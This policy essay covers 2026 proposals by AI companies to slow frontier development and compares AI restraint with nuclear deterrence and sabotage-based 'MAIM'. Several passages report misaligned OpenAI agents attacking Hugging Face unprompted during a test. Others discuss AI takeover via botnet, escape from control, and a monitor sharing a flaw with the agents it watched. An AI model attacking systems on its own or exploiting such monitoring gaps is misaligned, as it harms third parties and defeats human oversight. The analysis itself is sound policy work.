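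Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

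He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But endorsing it did not commit them to act. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape regulation for their own benefit.

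There was some reason for suspicion. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders had suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year, but the developers never did. By November 2026, The Washington Post was reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

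The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came closest to a joint commitment. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its strength is that six rivals made the same promise on the same day, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could also adopt all of these supervisory measures and train its next model just as fast.

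### Letting an inspector in

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of trust. An ordinary evaluator tests a finished model, often for a short time. An embedded one would have a desk, a badge and a company laptop, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and could watch how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its promises. Amodei compares this to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In his September essay, he committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

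The arrangement soon led to an analysis of Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November and based on about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

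The finding was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for a slower pace. It gives no sign that Anthropic had slowed down, though it doesn't prove that he broke his word, because the data ran only from mid-August to late October and the comparison was with the previous year. It also shows a limit to how much evaluators can build trust. A rival reading METR's report would have learned from a credible source that Anthropic was speeding up, which in a stag hunt is a reason to race.

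Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR is there by invitation, without the legal powers that bank supervisors have. The blogger Zvi, who praised the commitment, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. And an evaluator in one company can't see what the others are doing. Two rivals can trust each other's restraint only if both have evaluators and each believes the other's would report a breach.

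### Six weeks and fourteen days

The best evidence that a company can hold back voluntarily came on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several steps Anthropic had taken. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused general release of new frontier models. It also would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable for 14 days after training it.

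Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, which, if he is right, makes it quite different from OpenAI's pauses. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that over 100 more employees would follow.

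Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the six-week delay is nearly half of it. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the group's model underestimates the effect a little. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, and Amodei concedes in his notes that smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay.

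Both judgements can be true, because a company that delays can lose much of its lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives, particularly if its rivals are close behind.

The compulsory 14-day waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement more directly, by preventing each new model from starting work on its successor at once. It also gives people time to study the new model. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

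The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. A 14-day wait for each would buy 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same reasoning, the wait that Amodei wants from Congress would buy between 360 and 540 days. Häggström assumes that no progress happens during each wait, which he admits is optimistic. Lifland's model allows research to continue with older models, and it gives smaller figures:

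| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. They also rest on the assumptions that the 14-day wait stays in place the whole time AI is speeding up AI research, and that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

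Anthropic thinks 60 to 90 days is a sensible starting point for a wait that every company would observe, and it could adopt that wait immediately. It has adopted 14 days instead, which is 16–23% as long. Amodei describes the short wait as an experiment, so some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure. The rest looks like restraint that Anthropic gave up because its rivals might not match it.

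By Amodei's account, the six-week delay was costly. Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but only someone inside can confirm that it hasn't started pretraining one, so verifying the delay depends on embedded evaluators. It is too early to say whether Anthropic will keep to the delay while competitors continue. In September, Anthropic also said it had recently used about 6% of its research computing for safety, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Some safety work needs engineers more than chips, so the figure may understate the effort. But a longer delay would be more useful if that share rose.

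### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested a different form of restraint, in which developers would agree on limits to how capable their models may become and not cross them until people can better monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

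Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, and 10% gives about 2.3. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction.

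The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's published scores. The middle column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI says appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|
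| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open maths problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known; Pachocki expects new abilities |

In the table, each large jump in ability came with a modest improvement in prediction, so the score might serve as a warning that new abilities are coming. But nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at each level, so nobody knows where a safe limit would be.

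Pachocki lists other weaknesses himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies test their models on different texts, and some texts are much easier to predict than others. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable. If a binding limit applied only to perplexity, companies would have a strong incentive to invest in whatever it doesn't measure. OpenAI, however, wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

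Publishing its perplexity scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors can now see roughly where it stands. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An independent evaluator could partly solve this problem by running every company's model on the same secret text.

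The proposal has not yet restrained anybody. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until somebody fills in those details, a company can support the limit without giving up any training runs.

### Does the race to the top work?

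Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety as well as undermine it, through what he calls the "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it, and Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

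For competition to spread a safety practice, rivals must be able to see it, and copying it must be less of a burden than losing staff and customers. Embedded evaluators meet both conditions. Giving METR some desks and laptops is cheap for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on the day of the announcement. Safety policies spread in the same way. Within eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published their own frameworks.

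Slowing down, by contrast, benefits the competitors who don't copy it. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, a rival that carries on may win some of its customers. The rival might lose a few researchers who care about safety, but it would have to lose many before delaying its own model became worthwhile. The race to the top can therefore spread the use of evaluators and risk reports quite easily while doing little to slow AI development.

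Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety may even speed up AI development. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Zvi thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to match its safety standards, which he considers woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to candidates.

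Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The steps he announced in November fit that claim, but Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge counts against it. The pledge was the only practice on this list that would have made a company stop.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle as well as a strategic one. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks very much like one. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way. A good motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on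 competitive bidding, rejecting their argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because sharing information about dangerous flaws or letting evaluators in is fairly safe legally, but agreeing with competitors on how fast to train models is not.

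Antitrust law is a real obstacle to agreements among companies, but it doesn't stop any of them from slowing down alone. Anthropic, for example, could make its waiting period 60 days without anyone's permission. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because Congress, not the companies, would then be restricting competition. So antitrust law can explain why companies haven't agreed to a joint limit on their pace, but not why they do so little on their own.

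### Marketing, capture and open refusal

Many critics doubt that the companies want to slow down. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that when Anthropic suggested a temporary slowdown in June, Marcus called it "the most incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" and linked it to the company's expected stock market listing. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that the September calls had a commercial reason, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch.

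Marcus was right in June, when Anthropic had given up nothing. His description fits November less well, because Anthropic was by then holding back new models. The timing is also odd for a publicity stunt. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and announced the delay eleven days later, too late to help sell them. A cynic could answer that Anthropic waited because news of the delay might have put buyers off. The shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, so investors can't have been very alarmed by it.

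The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who thinks established companies would write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Compliance would be easier for a company with many lawyers. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. A company seeking protection from regulators and competitors would usually ask for federal rules that override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from liability.

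Others openly reject a slowdown. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Sacks argues that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up, and he has mocked Amodei's ideas about regulation as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

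Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. This is coherent if each company can be trusted to judge its own models, but it doesn't address the risk from a company that judges badly. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but it sells the chips the other companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost it a lot.

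Google's position is the least clear. Hassabis said Amodei's September essay pointed towards "the right path forward", but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This suggests that his endorsement had little effect on what the company released, though Google can't have been refusing to match Anthropic's delay, which had not yet been announced.

### Stopping alone

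Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports a proposal called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness (SURA), under which the leading AI companies would stop without waiting for an agreement. Alexander has argued against it, while Zvi and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it.

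In a stag hunt, stopping alone makes sense only if it changes what the rival does, which is the purpose of the second half of SURA. A frontier company that gave up billions because it thought its product might kill everyone would be far more convincing than one that published another essay. Stopping might persuade a government to act, or it might only send the company's customers to competitors. No leading company has tried it, so there is no direct evidence of which would happen.

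Amodei rejects both a unilateral stop and a general pause, chiefly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Until then, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would fit well within that lead. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and no American law could provide that without China's cooperation.

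## What does nuclear deterrence show about restraint between rivals?

A slowdown that included China would require restraint between two powerful states that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union showed such restraint for decades, when each could have destroyed the other. If fear of catastrophe kept them from fighting, perhaps it could also keep rivals from building an AI system that might escape their control.

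The usual explanation for restraint between nuclear rivals is mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by attacking.

### Why a first strike doesn't pay

Suppose a state is considering a surprise nuclear attack. It would gain *G* if its victim failed to hit back and lose *L* if the victim retaliated, and the chance of retaliation is *r*. If doing nothing is worth 0, the attack pays only if

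(1 − *r*)*G* > *rL*

which means that *r* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is 10 and the loss 990, the threshold is 1%. With an even chance of retaliation, attacking is worth 5 − 495 = −490 on average. Even a 2% chance makes it a losing bet, worth 9.8 − 19.8 = −10.

Retaliation therefore doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack, but the victim must still have working weapons, be willing to use them and know who attacked. Identifying the attacker is fairly easy with missiles, because satellites can detect their launch plumes, but it would be much harder with a bomb hidden in a ship's hold. If the victim is 90% likely to have working weapons and 90% likely to be willing to use them, but has only a 1% chance of identifying the attacker, then the chance of retaliation, *r*, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.8%, which is too low to deter the attack.

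Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterring a nuclear attack requires the ability to strike back after one. Many strategists in the 1950s thought that owning a few hydrogen bombs was enough. Wohlstetter considered a journalist's claim that ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles, and calculated that even in a very strong shelter, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the enemy's attack.

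A nuclear weapon used to retaliate has to survive the initial attack, receive the order to launch, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its target. If it has a 50% chance at each of these five steps, it will succeed about 3% of the time. The chance that at least one weapon succeeds is 27% with ten such weapons and 96% with a hundred.

That calculation assumes that the weapons succeed or fail independently. If a first strike killed everybody who could give the order, they would all fail together. The Soviet Union feared this, and in the 1980s it developed a system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had failed, a few officers in a bunker could launch the missiles themselves.

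The victim's willingness to retaliate is harder to explain. Destroying the enemy's cities wouldn't bring back its own, and it is hard to believe that a government would commit national suicide in response to a limited attack on an ally. Schelling (1980) offers a solution he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance". In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat is credible even if the driver would never crash on purpose, because at that speed they might crash by accident.

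The economist Thomas Schelling thought American forces in Europe worked in a similar way, because a small war there could grow into a nuclear one even if neither government wanted it to. In the example above, a one-in-twenty chance of this would be enough to deter an attacker, since it would make the attack worth 9.5 − 49.5 = −40. But deterrence then depends partly on a risk of accidental war, and Schelling observed that making a threat too safe can weaken it.

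Fear of attack can also give a state a reason to strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear could rationally increase the other's. Suppose that a state also loses 990 if it is struck first. If attacking carried an even chance of retaliation, the state would lose 490 on average by doing so. It would therefore do better to attack if it was more than about 50% sure that an enemy strike was coming. If retaliation was 95% likely, it would have to be about 95% sure. Forces that can survive an attack therefore make a crisis safer, because they make retaliation more likely. A false warning is extremely dangerous because it can convince a state that an enemy strike is coming.

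### A submarine, a test program and some sunlight

The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, and their crews endured extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). That night one of the submarines, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries while surrounded by American ships and planes.

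The captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up into searchlights, low-flying planes and cannon fire. According to accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), he thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

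Part of this is hearsay, because the men who reported the order were not on the conning tower. Arkhipov was there, but he left his own role out of his public account in 1997. If the men were right, deterrence had little to do with the outcome, because Savitsky thought the war had already started and so fear of starting one could not restrain him.

American leaders learned about the torpedo decades later. While their forces prepared for a possible invasion, they also didn't know that Soviet nuclear warheads had been in Cuba since 4 October, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). These weapons couldn't deter the Americans because American leaders didn't know they were there.

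On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, but he was not on board.

In a report to President Carter attached to William Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. But according to another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens that an attack was under way. The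 two accounts are hard to reconcile unless different headquarters reached different conclusions.

One of the false alarms of this period nearly reached the president. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when another false warning occurred. The Pentagon blamed the June warning on a worn-out 46-cent chip, which had replaced some 0s with 2s in messages giving the number of missiles. The same fault caused another false warning three days later, and some bomber crews started their engines, according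 to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile plumes.

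Petrov's case is more worrying than the American ones because US-Soviet relations were so bad at the time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. In November 1979, by contrast, low tension made people sceptical of the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

### Good organisation or good luck?

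All of these incidents ended safely, but scholars disagree about how much credit the organisations deserve. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) identifies two main schools of thought. One studies "high reliability organizations", which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists methods this school recommends, including constant vigilance and training, learning from near misses and simulating possible failures.

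The other school follows the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued that major accidents become more likely over time in systems that are very complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes others. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) explains that he expected this whatever steps people took to improve safety.

In *Limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan applies Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons and gives three reasons why the organisations that manage them can't be completely safe. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness and fail together. Tight coupling spreads a failure before anybody can stop it. And the people involved have their own interests to protect, which keeps them from learning from accidents.

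Brown took the optimistic side, telling Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The record partly supports him, because the satellites and radars were independent of the faulty display, and people checked them before doing anything irreversible.

The 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack, so a method meant to make organisations safer had caused the problem. Brown said that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Seven months after the alarm, a different fault produced much the same one, and engineers couldn't get the suspected chip to fail again. The senior State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained in 1979 of "complacency" about false alerts. The Soviet submarine commanders learned even less, since they left the B-59 incident out of their report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for nearly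 forty years.

Sagan seems to be right about learning, and the optimists are right that human checks worked. But false alarms in calm periods can't show how often those checks would fail in a real crisis. Sagan points out that if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension, officials might have launched bombers or done something worse. They would also have had very little time. In October 1979, a month before the NORAD alarm, Odom received a false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

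### What eighty years prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weaker evidence that deterrence is safe than it seems, because such a long record is quite likely even if the danger is considerable. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, and each year were independent of the others, the chance of avoiding it for 80 years would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of 60 years without one |
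|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 94% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3% | 9% | 16% |
| 5% | 2% | 5% |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the lower one. The difference matters because a yearly risk of 1% means a 55% chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years, while a risk of 0.1% means an 8% chance.

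The last column is there because 80 years overstates how long MAD has existed. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and it took until the 1960s for both sides to have large forces that could survive a first strike. The yearly risk can't have been constant either, since 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995.

The near misses don't show whether restraint between rivals is reliable. If there had been ten, each with a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still have avoided war about 35% of the time. The cases of Arkhipov and Petrov also don't show that officers can be relied on to stay calm, because if an officer in their position had panicked, the result would have been a war and not a near miss. Schelling made a similar point long before most of these incidents, when he wrote that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

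It is also uncertain how much of the restraint came from MAD. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the peace would have kept the superpowers from fighting even without nuclear weapons. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had none. Some scholars think a moral taboo on using them had developed by then, although fear of Soviet or Chinese involvement may also have played a part.

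### Using a weapon and building one

Even if MAD deserves all the credit for restraining the use of nuclear weapons, it did little to stop countries from building them, and by the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 warheads.

MAD can give states a reason to build more weapons, so two states' arsenals can grow even while they deter each other. In the example with five hurdles, a state needs 95 weapons for a 95% chance that at least one gets through. If the enemy's missiles become accurate enough to halve each weapon's chance of surviving, the state needs 191. The enemy sees those extra weapons as a threat to its own forces and builds more too, as in any security dilemma. This doesn't explain all 70,000 weapons, since military services also competed for budgets and planners kept finding new targets.

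Nuclear deterrence restrains the use of weapons that already exist, which is a serious problem for the comparison with AI. Barring an accident, a warhead in a silo does nothing until somebody launches it, whereas a dangerous AI system might cause harm before anybody decides to use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, and most of them were running a model that OpenAI had not released. The AI equivalent of nuclear restraint would be to train a dangerous system and then not deploy it, which could come too late.

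People also agree about what a nuclear strike does. Leaders argued about whether a war could stay limited, but no one doubted that a hydrogen bomb would destroy a city. There is no such agreement about AI. Suppose a developer should hold back if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%, the same threshold as in the first example. Two developers could then both act sensibly on their beliefs, yet one would go ahead because it accepted the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38%, and the other would stop because it accepted the AI experts' 3%.

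The order of gains and losses also differs. A country that launched a nuclear attack could expect retaliation within hours, before it had gained anything. With AI, the benefits come first. Each new model can earn money, speed up research and perhaps cure diseases, and the one that escapes control might look much like the one before it. Schelling observed that a driver whose car was perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid at sixty would have no way to make a moderate threat. AI developers don't know how capable a model must be to escape control, or whether any model will, and they are paid to keep making models more capable.

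The near misses are also a poor model for AI because the cautious response is different. Petrov's safest course was to tell his superiors that nothing was happening and wait. If an AI company does nothing, training continues, so somebody who sees a warning has to interrupt profitable work. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The scepticism that the world needed from Petrov could be disastrous in the person who reviews an AI system's odd behaviour.

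Sagan's warning about backups applies more directly. NORAD's staff recognized the false alarm because the satellites and radars did not depend on the computer that was wrong. METR, by contrast, relied heavily on a model that some of the attacking agents were also running. If a company uses one AI system to watch another with similar training, both may share a flaw that no human notices.

### Fear without an enemy

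Mutually assured destruction depends on a threat from a rival, but an AI developer could also hold back because it fears its own system. In some ways that fear would be a better deterrent. Nobody would have to identify an attacker or protect weapons from a first strike, and the danger would not depend on anyone's willingness to retaliate.

The making of the atomic bomb offers a small precedent for caution under competition. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others worked through the physics and concluded that it would not, so the project continued. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million, even though he believed he was racing Nazi Germany. Hubinger puts the risk from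 AI at 10%, which is more than thirty thousand times Compton's limit.

The calculation was reassuring, so nobody found out whether Compton would have stopped. AI developers also lack a theory like the one that let the physicists answer their question, so fear would have to restrain the developers while they were still uncertain.

Whether fear of an AI disaster could restrain states depends heavily on what they expect from their rivals. Suppose that in Tan's model the prize is 10, the cost is 1 and the loss from a disaster is 100. A state that is sure its rival will never deploy will hold back if it thinks deploying carries more than about an 8% chance of disaster. But if the state is sure its rival will deploy if it doesn't, and that the rival's system would be just as dangerous, it will hold back only if it puts that chance above 90%, because the risk of disaster is the same either way.

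Fear of one's own system can therefore replace a rival's threat if developers are almost certain the system would destroy them. If they put the probability between 8% and 90%, as many worried developers do, that fear restrains a state only if it trusts its rival.

Stronger evidence could raise those estimates, but it may be hard to get safely. Hiroshima and hundreds of later tests showed everybody what nuclear weapons could do, and humanity survived them. An incident in which people manage to switch off an AI system is much milder than a takeover, so developers can treat it as a warning or as proof that the off switch works, depending on how worried they already are.

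## Could states deter each other from building superintelligence?

A state that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to stop the rival's AI project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that such threats could keep any country from making a bid for AI dominance, and called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt is the former Google chairman who had asked whether humans wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn it off.

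The paper, published in March 2025, starts with a dilemma for any state that watches a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it might use the AI to find other states' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile shield, and their nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. Since either outcome threatens its survival, the state would rather wreck the project than wait.

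Leaders and thinkers have reasoned this way before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But no attack followed, and both countries got the bomb.

Hendrycks and his co-authors list several ways a state could interfere with a rival's project, in order of escalation. It could begin by spying, then secretly degrade the training of a model. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent for covert sabotage. If covert sabotage failed, the state could openly hack a data centre or its power supply, fire missiles at it, or threaten things unrelated to AI.

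Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in the position MAIM describes and only have to recognize it. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

They still think states must work to keep the standoff stable. States should explain what they would attack and how far they would go, and build data centres away from cities. They should also avoid fortifying the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The proposal is for the standoff to last only until states have better ways to check on each other.

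### Striking before instead of after

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state attacks a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, rather than retaliating after an attack as under mutual assured destruction (MAD). In their September 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say it therefore needs neither a secure second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

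Tan's model shows why threatening sabotage is attractive. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack stays safe, so a more destructive war makes attacking less appealing. In the AI race, a state that waits isn't safe, because a rival's disaster hits everyone. Sabotage would give it a way to protect itself.

But it does so by making surprise attacks part of the system. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of MAD, since the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation. He wrote an earlier critique of MAIM with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

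Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. Even if sabotage can work without the victim knowing who did it, a victim that guesses wrong could retaliate against an innocent country. Wildeford and Delaney add, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that AI systems might carry out attacks with no clear operator. Something like this happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If they had attacked a Chinese AI company during a crisis, Beijing might well have taken it for American sabotage.

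### Would a rival see the threshold coming?

The three RAND critics doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold exists. A country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to fight over, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing" problem.

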